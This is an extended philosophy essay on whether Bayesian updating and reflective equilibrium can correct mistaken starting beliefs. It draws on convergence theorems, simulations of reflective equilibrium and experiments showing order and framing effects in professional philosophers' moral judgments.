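Suppose a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, but the learner is certain that its rate is either 30 or 50 per cent, and thinks these equally likely. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 50 per cent by 5/3, because a coin with that rate is more likely to land heads. Each tail multiplies them by 5/7. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, the odds are

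(5/3)^70 × (5/7)^30 ≈ 1.4 × 10^11.

She favours the false hypothesis that the coin is fair over the other by about 140 billion to one, even though she has made no mistake in her reasoning. More tosses will only make her more confident.

The hypothesis she left out fits the tosses about 3,700 times better than the one she accepts. If a friend showed her this, she might realize she had excluded it too quickly. Philosophers sometimes help people in this way, by pointing out a neglected possibility. But if she understood the hypothesis from the start and gave it zero probability, the rule for revising odds can never raise that probability, since zero multiplied by anything is zero. If she had given the true rate even one chance in a million, then after 140 heads in 200 tosses she would have favoured it over a fair coin by about 28 to 1.

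So an error can't be corrected if the truth has a prior of zero, though it may be if the prior is only very small. If the counter-inductivist is certain that nature works like a box from which balls are drawn without replacement, even a long run of sunrises will never persuade him otherwise.

Even a learner who treats the truth as a real possibility from the start can miss it if she has to choose what to try. The economist Michael Rothschild proved this in 1974 for a shopkeeper who must learn from experience which of two prices brings in more money. On days when he charges one price, he learns nothing about the other. Even if he follows the best possible policy, he may settle on the worse price and keep it forever.

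A gambler's choice between two slot machines shows why. She knows that the first pays out half the time, and she thinks the second is equally likely to pay out 70 or 30 per cent of the time. In fact it pays out 70 per cent of the time. If she tries it and loses three times in a row, which happens to 27 in every 1,000 people in her position, her confidence that it is the better kind falls to 7 per cent. If a win in the next round is worth only 90 per cent as much to her as a win now, finding out more is no longer worthwhile, and she does best to return to the first machine. She never goes back to the second, because playing the first gives her no new information about it.

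Doob's theorem assumes that relevant data keep arriving, so it doesn't help someone whose data stop. A philosopher may be in this position if he reads a few weak papers from some school and concludes that the rest are probably not worth reading. That decision could be sensible given how little time anyone has, but it means he never reads the papers that would have changed his mind.

### Must a Bayesian be overconfident?

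In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot treats the theorems as an embarrassment for Bayesians, though they can look like good news. Belot argues that they make a kind of arrogance compulsory, because Bayesians have to be certain that they will converge to the truth.

Suppose a woman will see an endless series of coin tosses and wonders whether, from some point on, the coin will land only tails. No finite number of tosses can settle this. If she is open-minded, meaning that whatever she has seen so far, some further run of tosses would make her think it likely and another would make her think it unlikely, then some endless series would push her back and forth forever, and she would never settle on the right answer. By one standard mathematical way of comparing infinite sets, almost all series do this. Yet she must assign zero probability to seeing such a series.

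Adam Elga answered in *Bayesian humility* that Bayesians can avoid the arrogance by giving up a rule called countable additivity. Under this rule, if infinitely many possibilities exclude one another and we can put them in a numbered list, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. A person breaks the rule if she thinks a lottery is equally likely to pick any whole number, because she has to give each number a probability of zero, and the zeros don't add up to one. Doob's theorem depends on the rule, so a Bayesian who gives up the rule can be less than fully confident that she will find the truth. Elga argues that doing so doesn't make her view more subjective.

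*Deceptive Credences* (2020) argues that the modest opinions Elga recommends can be deceptive, meaning that they move towards certainty in a false hypothesis as evidence comes in. The same charge applies to a proposal by Nielsen and Stewart. They think that some of Belot's critics have misread his argument as relying on overly strong conditions that he doesn't endorse, and that a more compelling version is available (*Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, 2019).

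Another reply is that after any finite number of tosses, a Bayesian can admit that she may still be far from the truth and calculate how likely this is. That seems humble enough for most practical purposes. But her calculation uses her own prior, so it leaves out the possibility that the prior has excluded the truth. The learner who allowed only 30 and 50 per cent would calculate a tiny risk of error after 100 tosses. Like the outlook of Bex-Priestley's expressivist, hers doesn't allow for the doubt that an onlooker would raise.

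### Theories that predict the same observations

Doob's theorem also requires that different hypotheses predict different data. *A Bayesian approach to functional regression* (2023) includes a small technical case in which they don't. Swapping the labels of its model's components leaves every prediction unchanged, so the paper can prove convergence to the truth only up to a swap of labels.

Mislabelled components do no harm, but many philosophical disagreements have the same structure. Suppose the woman who thinks the world is five minutes old favours her view over ours by 99 to 1. She believes in a young world that looks old in every detail, so each fossil is exactly as likely on her view as on ours. Each fossil therefore multiplies her odds by 1, and after a million fossils they are still 99 to 1. A geologist who began with the opposite odds will also keep them. The two can agree perfectly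 about what the next excavation will turn up, which is the kind of agreement Blackwell and Dubins's theorem concerns, without ever moving closer on the age of the world.

Similarly, David Lewis's theory of other universes predicts the same experiences as its denial, because those universes would have no effect on ours. Caligula and his victims could agree on every fact about pain and still disagree about whether it is a reason to stop causing it. If nothing they could observe is more probable on one moral view than on the other, any preference between the views must already be in their priors.

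Philosophers may object that they have other evidence, because their judgments about imaginary cases count for or against a theory. If we treat these judgments as data, moral theories can differ in what they lead us to expect. Someone who thinks that torture is wrong, and that people are fairly good at detecting wrongness, will expect most people to recoil from it. But this expectation depends largely on the second assumption. Caligula can say that people recoil from torture because they are squeamish, and then their reaction is just as likely on his view as on ours. To count it as evidence against him, we have to assume that the people who recoil can detect wrongness better than chance.

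## Reflective equilibrium tested by argument and by computer simulation

Philosophers who use judgments about cases as evidence usually seek reflective equilibrium between those judgments and their principles, and rarely assign the judgments probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. If it can lead people from bad starting points to the truth, few philosophical errors are beyond correction. It is hard to think of another philosophical method that could do this if reflective equilibrium can't.

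### Goodman, Rawls and Lewis

Nelson Goodman described the method in 1955 when he asked what justifies our rules of inference. He answered that we amend a rule if it leads to an inference we are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. When the rules and inferences agree, they help justify each other.

John Rawls named reflective equilibrium and applied it to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He admitted only considered judgments, which a person makes confidently while calm, reasonably well informed and with nothing to gain or lose. They may concern a single case or a very general principle. In narrow equilibrium, she finds principles that match these judgments and smooths out a few irregularities. Rawls preferred wide equilibrium, in which she also considers rival principles and arguments and may change her mind completely.

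In his best-known argument, he imagines people choosing principles for their society without knowing what position they will occupy in it. If that seems a fair way to choose, we have a reason to accept the principles they would pick. But if those principles had repugnant results, we would have a reason to change the conditions of the choice and try again.

David Lewis was more permissive. He wrote that our intuitions are "simply opinions", like our philosophical theories, and that a philosopher can reasonably aim to bring these opinions into equilibrium.

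### How a repair can lose a true belief

A small example from Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, shows what such adjustments can do. Suppose a woman begins with three judgments:

- A judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
- A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
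- A bystander on a bridge must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five.

She then comes across the principle that a person must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else. It explains her judgments about the judge and the bridge, but it also implies that the bystander must not divert the trolley.

She can keep the principle and reverse her judgment about diverting the trolley, or she can keep all three judgments and reject the principle. Suppose the three judgments are true, which makes the principle false. If she rejects the principle, she makes no mistake. If she keeps it, her beliefs become more coherent but less accurate, because she began with three true beliefs and now has four, two of which are false.

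If the principle had been true, the same repair would have corrected an error. Noticing the conflict is useful either way, because she learns from it that at least one of the four claims is false.

### Kelly and McGrath's random killer

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised a more serious problem in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). They imagined a man who judges that people are morally required to kill at random from time to time. He makes this judgment calmly and confidently, and has nothing to gain from it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

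1. Whether a judgment is considered depends on how a person makes it and holds it, and not on what it says.
2. So the judgment that random killing is required could be a considered judgment.
3. The man could follow the method perfectly and still hold this judgment at the end, because he could revise whatever else conflicted with it.
4. His belief would still be unreasonable.
5. So following the method perfectly isn't enough to make a person's beliefs reasonable.

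The man resembles Caligula, but Kelly and McGrath draw a stronger conclusion than that a careful reasoner can be wrong. They deny that reflective equilibrium always leads to justified beliefs. Many of its admirers would concede that it can lead to false beliefs, as long as those beliefs are justified.

A defender could exclude the man by letting people start only from reasonable judgments. Kelly and McGrath themselves conclude that a person should start with all and only the judgments they are justified in holding at the time. But then something other than the method makes the man's judgment unjustified and ours justified, and we would like to know what it is. The defender must either admit any judgment, in which case the method can end in absurdity, or admit only reasonable ones, in which case most of the interesting work is done before the method begins.

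One could reply that this is true of every method, since nobody blames logic when a valid argument from absurd premises has an absurd conclusion. That seems fair, but logicians don't say that a conclusion is justified merely because it follows from what someone already believed, whereas defenders of reflective equilibrium say that beliefs are justified because they fit together after reflection. If these defenders give up that claim, they accept much of what Chappell says about the importance of starting in the right place.

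### Can a wider search or stricter entry rules keep the killer out?

The man has so far considered little besides his own opinion, but in wide equilibrium he would have to consider every serious rival to it. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, defends a "radical" version in which people may revise any judgment, however firmly they first held it. On this version, they should also study what others believe and look for experiences that offset the biases of their upbringing. A white middle-class man, for example, might watch a film about the daily lives of black working-class women. The killer might spend time with bereaved families, and in practice this would probably change most people's minds.

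Nothing guarantees that the killer would change his mind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, principles and theories affect the outcome of reflective equilibrium only by influencing the person's own judgments. If the killer finds the arguments weak and the families' grief irrelevant, he can keep his view.

He might also invent a theory of human nature that makes random killing look sensible. The philosopher Norman Daniels proposed that a background theory adds support to a moral principle only if it rests on different judgments from those that support the principle directly. This rule would stop the killer from counting the same judgment twice, but that judgment could still support his principle directly.

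Restrictions on considered judgments don't reliably exclude him either. Knight rejects any judgment that depends on faulty logic or a factual mistake. This excludes a man who thinks random killings prevent earthquakes, but not one who thinks they are simply a duty.

Rawls's requirement that we use only confident judgments may even make things worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person with far-right commitments who feels some faint attraction to equality and liberty. If he may use only his confident judgments, he has to discard the ones most likely to improve his outlook. Knight gives another reason to drop the requirement. Suppose someone tentatively accepts all ten judgments that one principle implies. She accepts only one of the ten that a rival principle implies, but she is completely sure of it. If only confident judgments count, she should favor the rival principle,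 which seems strange.

Most defenders of reflective equilibrium refuse to limit the starting judgments to justified ones, because they think reflection should determine which judgments are justified. This position is consistent, but it allows the killer's judgments as a starting point.

### McPherson's criticism

People can also have bizarre ways of revising their judgments. In *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, McPherson imagines Joe, who responds to a conflict among his judgments about capital punishment by forming a new belief about the moral value of art. On reflection, Joe thinks this is a perfectly good response. Rawls asks only that people revise their judgments with conviction, so Joe seems to be following the method of reflective equilibrium.

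A more realistic example is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a fair coin is more likely to land tails after a run of heads. Psychologists have found people who commit the fallacy and also endorse the rule behind it. Their rule and their inferences agree, so on Goodman's account both would seem justified. A good explanation of the mistake may not change their minds. McPherson recalls losing money to a friend at a probability puzzle even after the friend had clearly explained the right answer.

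Rawls does impose some standards on everyone, such as consistency, whether or not they care about it. McPherson asks why we shouldn't also forbid indifference to pain on Tuesdays. We could require people to begin from reasonable judgments and revise them in reasonable ways, but nearly everyone who thinks ethical inquiry is possible would agree to that, including people who disagree about almost every question of method.

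Wide equilibrium has a similar problem. The psychologist Joshua Greene has argued that judgments like the one about pushing the man off the bridge are rationalizations of emotional reactions, and that we shouldn't trust them. Anyone seeking wide equilibrium has to consider this argument. But the method gives her no way to decide whether to accept it, and so no way to decide whether her judgment about the bridge should count. T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, says it ultimately amounts to the truism that we should consider the arguments for all possible views and assess them on their merits. McPherson thinks the method can't be quite that uncontroversial, since Scanlon also rejects views that give some judgments a special authority from the start.

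The most sympathetic defence is that the method describes what is rational from a person's own point of view. If the Tuesday man makes his judgments more coherent, he can see this as an improvement, whereas he would be alarmed if he suddenly acquired our opinion about Tuesdays. McPherson grants this for the sake of argument, but imagines another man, who trusts his moral judgments most when they are unstable and he is biased. By his own standards, this man should avoid reflective equilibrium. Ethics is also a shared inquiry, like science, and scientists don't have to wait for a consistent crank to agree with them.

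These objections show that the method cannot certify beliefs on its own. Calling the method "irrelevant" still seems too strong, since the woman learned something important when she found that her three judgments conflicted with her principle.

McPherson also suspects that the order in which people encounter arguments affects which views they end up with. If so, there may be no single view that a given person would hold in wide equilibrium. Kelly and McGrath assumed, for the sake of argument, that each person would reach just one view, but thought that people with different starting points could still reach very different ones. Philosophers have recently used simulated reasoners to test these claims about what happens when people follow the method.

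### A formal model

In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) represent a topic as a fixed list of sentences and their negations, together with the arguments that connect them. The sentences a simulated person accepts are her *commitments*, and the sentences she uses as principles are her *theory*. Her theory has to be consistent, but her commitments may conflict as long as she never accepts both a sentence and its negation.

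The model scores her position on three measures. *Account* is how closely her commitments match what her theory implies. *Systematicity* is high when she has few principles and they settle many sentences. *Faithfulness* is how much she has kept of her original commitments, and she loses nothing by adding new ones. Each measure has a maximum of 1, and her total is a weighted average:

total = (weight of account × account) + (weight of systematicity × systematicity) + (weight of faithfulness × faithfulness)

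The weights add up to 1. The person first chooses the theory that gives the highest total with her present commitments. Then she chooses the commitments that give the highest total with that theory. She repeats the two steps until neither changes anything, breaking ties at random. She is in *full* equilibrium if no other position has a higher total and her commitments are exactly what her theory implies.

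We can use this model to score the two ways of repairing the trolley judgments. If the woman keeps the principle, it settles all four claims by itself, so her systematicity is perfect. She has reversed one original commitment out of four claims, so her faithfulness is 1 − (1/4)², or about 0.94. If she keeps her judgments, she has to list them as three separate principles. That is two principles beyond the first, which we divide by the four claims they all settle, so her systematicity is 1 − (2/4)², or 0.75. The last two columns use different weights for account, systematicity and faithfulness, in that order.

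| | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Total with weights 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | Total with weights 0.55, 0.05, 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the principle, reverse a judgment | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.994 | 0.975 |
| Keep the judgments, reject the principle | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.913 | 0.988 |

Freivogel uses the first set of weights, and the simulated woman reverses her judgment about diverting the trolley. With the second set, which counts faithfulness much more heavily, she would do better to keep it. The first set makes her give up a true belief if her three judgments are true, and the second prevents her from correcting a mistake if the principle is true. Beisbart and colleagues point out that philosophers have argued for years about whether reflective equilibrium is too conservative, although the answer depends on weights that hardly anyone had specified.

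Their simulated people are good at finding equilibrium. In 500 trials with random starting commitments, 95 per cent ended in a position with the highest possible total, and 75 per cent of those positions were full equilibria. When the weights varied at random instead, the figures were 88 and 65 per cent.

Beisbart and colleagues also prove that for every position with the highest possible total, there are starting commitments that lead to it. They consider this good news for defenders of the method, because every full equilibrium can be reached. But it adds to the worry about the random killer. Suppose he begins with the principle that random killing is required and accepts everything it implies and nothing else. He has only one principle, his commitments match it perfectly, and he has not changed them, so his total is exactly 1 and no revision could improve it.

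### Freivogel's study of convergence

Freivogel used the model to test whether people who start with different commitments end up closer together. The computer generated 13,000 imaginary topics, each with seven sentences and their negations, linked by five to eight random arguments. For each topic, it generated two people with random starting commitments.

About half of them, 13,621, could reach at least one full equilibrium, and 77 per cent of these could reach only one. The other 23 per cent could reach different full equilibria from the same start, depending on how they settled ties. On 2,444 topics, each of the two people could reach exactly one full equilibrium. They reached the same one on 648 of these topics, or 27 per cent.

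Freivogel thinks requiring identical results is too strict, and looks for weaker forms of agreement. Two people's views are compatible if someone could accept both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7 per cent at the start to 31 per cent at the end. Some of this increase came from people removing contradictions from their own views, since a pair counts as incompatible if either person's commitments are inconsistent. But 17 per cent of the pairs that began compatible ended up incompatible, usually because any theory that covered both people's commitments would have been too unwieldy.

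The results depend on the weights, as this selection from the study shows. The last column gives the number of different end points for a typical topic when people started from every possible set of commitments.

| Weights for account, systematicity and faithfulness | Pairs with the same result | Compatible at the start | Compatible at the end | End points per topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18% | 57% | 16 |
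| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7% | 31% | 22 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13% | 23% | 55 |

The more the simulated people care about having a simple and far-reaching theory, the more they agree. Freivogel suggests that this is because few theories are both simple and far-reaching. But people who share a preference for simplicity will agree whether or not the truth is simple. In the trolley example, everyone who began with those three judgments and shared this preference would give up the one about diverting the trolley.

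Some critics complain that reflective equilibrium can justify almost anything. With seven sentences there are 2,186 possible sets of starting commitments, so 22 end points is a large reduction. But on all 30 topics Freivogel examined in this way, every sentence belonged to at least one end point, and so did its negation. The method therefore ruled out most combinations of beliefs but no individual belief. Freivogel replies that people who discovered such drastic disagreement should doubt that they were really in equilibrium and think again. That may be good advice, but the simulated people never meet, so the study can't show what would happen if they followed it.

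### Why people with the same starting point can drift apart

In Freivogel's study, everyone can survey a whole topic at once. Philosophers more often think of cases one at a time, and *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter 2023) models ten people who work this way. Each case is a string of answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent intended the harm. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the proportion of answers that may differ from the central case before the principle no longer applies. Some cases come with an intuition about whether the principle should cover them.

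When an intuition conflicts with a person's principle, she can change the central case, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition or postpone the decision. Once she has classified a case, she never reclassifies it. These rules ensure that everyone reaches an equilibrium of their own.

Suppose two people share a principle that covers the central case *yes, yes, yes, no* and any case that differs from it in one answer. Both feel the principle should also cover *no, yes, yes, yes*, which differs in two. To include it, one changes the first answer of her central case to *no*, and the other changes the last answer of his to *yes*. When they then consider *no, yes, no, no*, she accepts it and he rejects it, even though they started with the same principle and intuition and neither made a mistake.

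Small choices like this accumulate. When the ten people began with different principles, they ended with nearly ten different equilibria on average. They agreed more when they all began with the same principle, but they still drifted apart, and more so as the number of cases with intuitions increased. This is odd if we think of intuitions as evidence, since more shared evidence usually brings people together. In this model, each new intuition gives people another chance to resolve a conflict differently.

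Baumgaertner and Lassiter could produce close agreement, but only by making the ten people almost identical. The people had to share, among other things, a starting principle, a usual way of resolving conflicts, a ranking of which features matter most and the order in which they considered cases. It helped if all the intuitions depended on one key feature, but only when there were few intuitions. Baumgaertner and Lassiter infer that when real communities agree, their members have probably influenced one another. For example, judges follow precedents, and philosophy teachers tell students which verdict on a famous case most people accept.

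The two studies' results are closer than they look, because Baumgaertner and Lassiter count people as agreeing only if their equilibria are identical, and Freivogel's pairs usually failed that test too. The ban on reversing earlier decisions probably also makes agreement harder, and real philosophers do sometimes reverse theirs.

### Putting the truth in by hand

These simulations measure how well a person's beliefs fit together and how closely they match other people's, but none of them specifies which sentences are true. People can come to agree more without becoming any more likely to be right, as when witnesses adjust their stories to match.

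A modeller could mark some sentences as true and count how many of them each person ends up believing. She would then have to decide how often people's starting commitments are true, and her results would depend heavily on that decision. If she made everyone fairly reliable at the start, she would be assuming that people begin in roughly the right place.

This is easy to do for a single case. One example in Beisbart and colleagues has seven claims. Claim 1 implies claims 3, 4 and 5 and rules out claim 6. Claim 2 implies claims 5, 6 and 7 and rules out claim 4. A woman begins by accepting claims 3 to 7. Suppose that only claims 1 and 4 are false, so four of her five beliefs are true.

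Theories built around claim 1 and claim 2 suit her commitments equally well, so at the first step she chooses between them at random. She ends with six beliefs either way, but all six are true if she picks claim 2 and only two are true if she picks claim 1. Both positions are full equilibria with the same total.

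## Experiments on whether philosophical training improves judgment

The simulated reasoners in Beisbart and colleagues' model never make reasoning mistakes. Chappell's argument doesn't require real philosophers to be that reliable, but it does assume that training makes their views more coherent, even if it can't correct a bad starting point. Several research groups have tested this assumption by giving professional philosophers short moral puzzles and comparing their answers with other people's.

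### The expertise defence

Philosophers often use immediate judgments about imaginary cases as evidence. These judgments are called intuitions. In one of Judith Jarvis Thomson's examples, a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy man and transplanting his organs into them. Most people immediately judge that she shouldn't, and some philosophers count this judgment against the theory that we should always do whatever has the best results.

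Experimenters have found that ordinary people's intuitions depend on things that seem to have nothing to do with what is right, such as which of two cases they read first. Most of the participants were university students, so defenders of the method replied that trained philosophers' intuitions are the ones that matter. According to Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, this reply, called the expertise defence, succeeds only if philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and are less influenced by irrelevant factors.

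### Changing the order of two cases

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave moral cases to philosophers, academics in other subjects and people outside universities. One pair of cases described two ways of saving five people from a runaway trolley, either by diverting it towards one person or by pushing someone into its path. Participants rated both acts on a seven-point scale, and the researchers varied which act came first. The table shows how many people gave the two acts the same rating, using figures from Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (2011).

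| | Diverting came first | Pushing came first |
|---|---|---|
| People outside universities | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other subjects | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics (91 people) | 50% | 75% |

People who read about pushing first usually condemned it and then judged the diversion almost as harshly. Those who read about the diversion first were more likely to accept it while still condemning the pushing. The order affected philosophers' judgments at least as much as other people's, though the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found much the same with other pairs, such as taking a drowning man's life vest and failing to offer him one.

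They then asked about the doctrine of double effect, according to which it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. The doctrine would explain why pushing is worse than diverting. Of the philosophers who had read about the diversion first, 62 per cent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who had read about the pushing first. Some of them had apparently adopted a principle to fit verdicts that the order had helped to produce. Their principles and verdicts agreed, so they did well by the standard of reflective equilibrium. But like the people in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulation, they would have reached a different equilibrium if they had read the cases in another order.

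#### A second study with more time to think

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tried to give philosophers a better chance of avoiding bias. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. Some participants read a version of the trolley problem in which a trapdoor drops the victim in front of the trolley, rather than one in which someone pushes the victim.

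Across all participants, 24 per cent rated pushing and diverting the same when the diversion came first, and 45 per cent did when it came second. With the trapdoor, the figures were 46 and 70 per cent. The average rating of the diversion was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, on a scale where 7 meant extremely bad, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. People in the reflective group took roughly twice as long to answer, but the order affected them just as much.

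Among professors who specialized in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two acts the same when the diversion came first and 56 per cent when it came second. For other philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 per cent. Philosophers as a whole showed a slightly smaller order effect than other academics in one analysis. Neither difference between groups was statistically significant.

The earlier result about double effect did not replicate. Philosophers endorsed the doctrine at nearly the same rate (59 and 62 per cent) whichever case came first. But 32 per cent of those who had read about the trapdoor said that harming someone face to face is better than harming them less personally, compared with 22 per cent of those who had read about the push. Other academics showed no clear change. The claim that order affects philosophers' verdicts is therefore well supported, but it is much less certain how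 far order affects their principles.

#### Could the changes be reasonable?

Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood pointed out that people may learn something from the first case that bears on the second. A beginner who has just condemned the push might reasonably examine the diversion more closely. This is harder to believe of ethicists who have known both cases for years.

Regina Rini was puzzled that the order of familiar cases affected philosophers' judgments at all. If someone asked Peter Singer whether we must save a drowning child, he wouldn't have to work out an answer, because he has defended one for decades. She suggested that many of the philosophers had never settled on a view about trolley cases, or knew that their view wavered, and so would be unlikely to base a theory on it. But 40 per cent of the philosophers in the second study said they already had a stable opinion, and the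 order affected them as much as it affected the others. Rini replied that people may be reluctant to call a professional opinion unstable, and that researchers should test philosophers on the intuitions they use in their own work.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by their results too. They still suspect that people with enough expertise would resist these effects, though they found no sign of this.

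The experiments compared similar groups, and each participant saw a given pair in only one order, so the results can't show that any particular person answered inconsistently. A gap of 19 percentage points suggests that at least 19 per cent of philosophers would have answered differently in the other order, while the rest may have given the same answer in either. Even so, this instability is a problem for long arguments. If a theory depends on three intuitions, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of being stable, the chance that all three are stable is only 51 per cent.

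### Describing the same choice in different words

The second study also used a famous problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In it, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme will save 200. The other has a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read this version. Others read that 600 people would die under the first programme, and that the second carried a one in four chance that nobody would die and a three in four chance that all 800 would.

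On the first such problem they read, 32 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the wording mentioned people saved, and 79 per cent when it mentioned deaths. Among other academics, the figures were 43 and 83 per cent. Philosophers who described themselves as experts on the effects of wording did no better.

The psychologist David Mandel suggested that people read "200 will be saved" as "*at least* 200", which would make the safe programme the better choice under that wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second problem people read, but answers to that problem moved towards those given under the opposite wording. A simpler defence is that both programmes save 200 people on average, so a philosopher who finds them equally good can let the wording decide without contradicting herself, though she would probably be embarrassed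 to learn that she had.

#### One's own act and another person's

Tobia and colleagues used a story by Bernard Williams in which a captain is about to shoot twenty villagers but offers to free nineteen if a visitor shoots one. Some participants read that they were the visitor, and others read that the visitor was a man called Jim. Among 40 undergraduates, 19 per cent thought they were morally obliged to shoot, but 53 per cent thought Jim was. The 62 philosophers showed the opposite pattern, with 36 per cent thinking they were obliged to shoot and 9 per cent thinking Jim was.

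Tobia and colleagues found the same reversal in a trolley case. They asked 49 philosophers whether it was permissible to divert the trolley. Of those who imagined themselves at the switch, 89 per cent said it was, compared with 64 per cent of those who imagined a stranger called John there. In an earlier study of undergraduates by Thomas Nadelhoffer and Adam Feltz, the figures were 65 and 90 per cent respectively. If the results were sound, philosophers would have different intuitions from students without having better ones. A defender of philosophical expertise could say philosophers trust their own motives more than Jim's, but Tobia and colleagues would then want evidence that the philosophers' motives are better.

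These groups were small, and later work has not supported the result. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five similar effects on moral philosophers and laypeople in a larger, preregistered online study. Whether the person in the story was "you" or someone else made no significant difference to either group's judgments. They also mention another failed replication.

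The early finding that a clean smell in the room swayed philosophers' moral judgments also looks doubtful now. In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, Knobe (2025) contrasts the poor record of experiments in which a subtle cue supposedly changes people's behaviour with the much better record of experiments on wording.

#### A possible advantage for philosophers

In one of Horvath and Wiegmann's cases, a man on a pier can make a noise that will draw a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will kill a fisherman on the way. They asked some people whether he should make a noise that would result in the swimmers being saved, and others whether he should make one that would result in the fisherman being killed. The wording significantly affected laypeople's answers but not philosophers'. In the disease problem, it affected both groups. Across all five cases, the effect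 was somewhat larger for laypeople, but the difference was not significant.

The shark result is the best evidence in these experiments that ethicists sometimes resist a distortion that affects other people, but it is not very strong. One of the researchers acknowledged that the laypeople's result would no longer be significant after correcting for multiple tests, though he still expected it to hold up. And a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other doesn't by itself show that the groups differ. Horvath and Wiegmann add that philosophers couldn't have predicted from the armchair which distortions they would resist, so they would have to establish their expertise by experiment, one effect at a time.

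### Personality and free will

Compatibilists believe that people can act freely and be responsible for what they do even if earlier events determine everything that happens. Among people without philosophical training, extraverts tend to find this slightly more plausible than introverts do. In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) asked whether knowledge of the debate removes this difference.

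In one study, German participants filled in a personality questionnaire, judged a case in which everything is determined, and took a test of ten true-or-false statements about the free will debate. The test measured their expertise directly, so the study didn't rely on their qualifications. Participants lost a point for each wrong answer, to discourage guessing. Those who knew more were less inclined towards compatibilism. But among people with the same level of knowledge, those higher in warmth, which is one part of extraversion, were more inclined towards it. Warmth accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in participants' judgments.

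That effect is small, and it may not extend to the abstract question philosophers care about most, whether free will is compatible with determinism. *Extraversion and compatibilist intuitions* (Feltz and Cokely, 2019) combined the available studies and found that the connection with extraversion was clearest in emotional cases such as murder. For cases with little emotional content, including the abstract question, the estimate was so imprecise that there might be no connection.

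Schulz and colleagues' finding also differs in kind from the order effects. A warm compatibilist and a cooler incompatibilist may each keep to one answer, defend it well and never contradict themselves. Their temperaments may have given them different starting points, which training left largely in place. If so, the result illustrates Chappell's claim that expertise works on whatever starting points people bring to it, and it isn't evidence that philosophers are incoherent.

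### What philosophers do better

Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite two studies with results more favorable to philosophers. Jonathan Livengood and colleagues found in 2010 that philosophers did unusually well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of simple math problems with tempting wrong answers. In its best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people answer ten. In 1991, Deanna Kuhn found that philosophy graduate students were much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than other groups, including schoolteachers.

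These results support the assumption that philosophers are good at reasoning, but not necessarily that philosophy made them so. People who enjoy checking a tempting answer may be more likely to become philosophers. In a 1986 study, undergraduates did no better on a standard reasoning puzzle after a 40-hour course in formal logic.

Kilov (2020), in *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters*, gives a reason to expect that philosophers who check their sums may still not notice that the order of two stories is influencing them. Expert skills often fail to transfer even to similar tasks. Air-traffic controllers keep track of many aircraft at once, but did no better than other people when researchers tested their memory for shapes and colours. Professional baseball players who regularly hit balls travelling at over 150 kilometres an hour couldn't hit a champion softball pitcher's throws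 at 110. Kilov therefore doubts that philosophers have a general set of thinking tools that works on any subject. The bat-and-ball result suggests that some of their carefulness carries over, but a philosopher who can find the flaw in a colleague's paper on free will may still miss one in her own answers to a questionnaire.

In defence of philosophical expertise, Kauppinen argues in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* that skill with thought experiments requires considering scenarios in context, and a questionnaire removes most of that context. Philosophers writing about trolleys normally have a theory in view, compare many variants and face critics who have thought of others. The 15-second wait in the second study was a poor substitute for that process. *Philosophical expertise under the microscope* distinguishes several kinds of expertise for different philosophical tasks and concludes that the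 expertise defence is partly right. These replies are reasonable, but they rely on later discussion to correct intuitions that were unreliable to begin with. The corrections may also depend on chance, such as which variant a critic raises first.

### Can philosophers learn from feedback?

Years of experience make livestock judges, chess players and weather forecasters much better at their central task, but generally don't do the same for stockbrokers, clinical psychiatrists and people who make long-term political forecasts. As Bach explains in *In Defence of Armchair Expertise*, researchers agree that the difference depends largely on feedback. A weather forecaster who predicts rain, for example, finds out the next day whether she was right.

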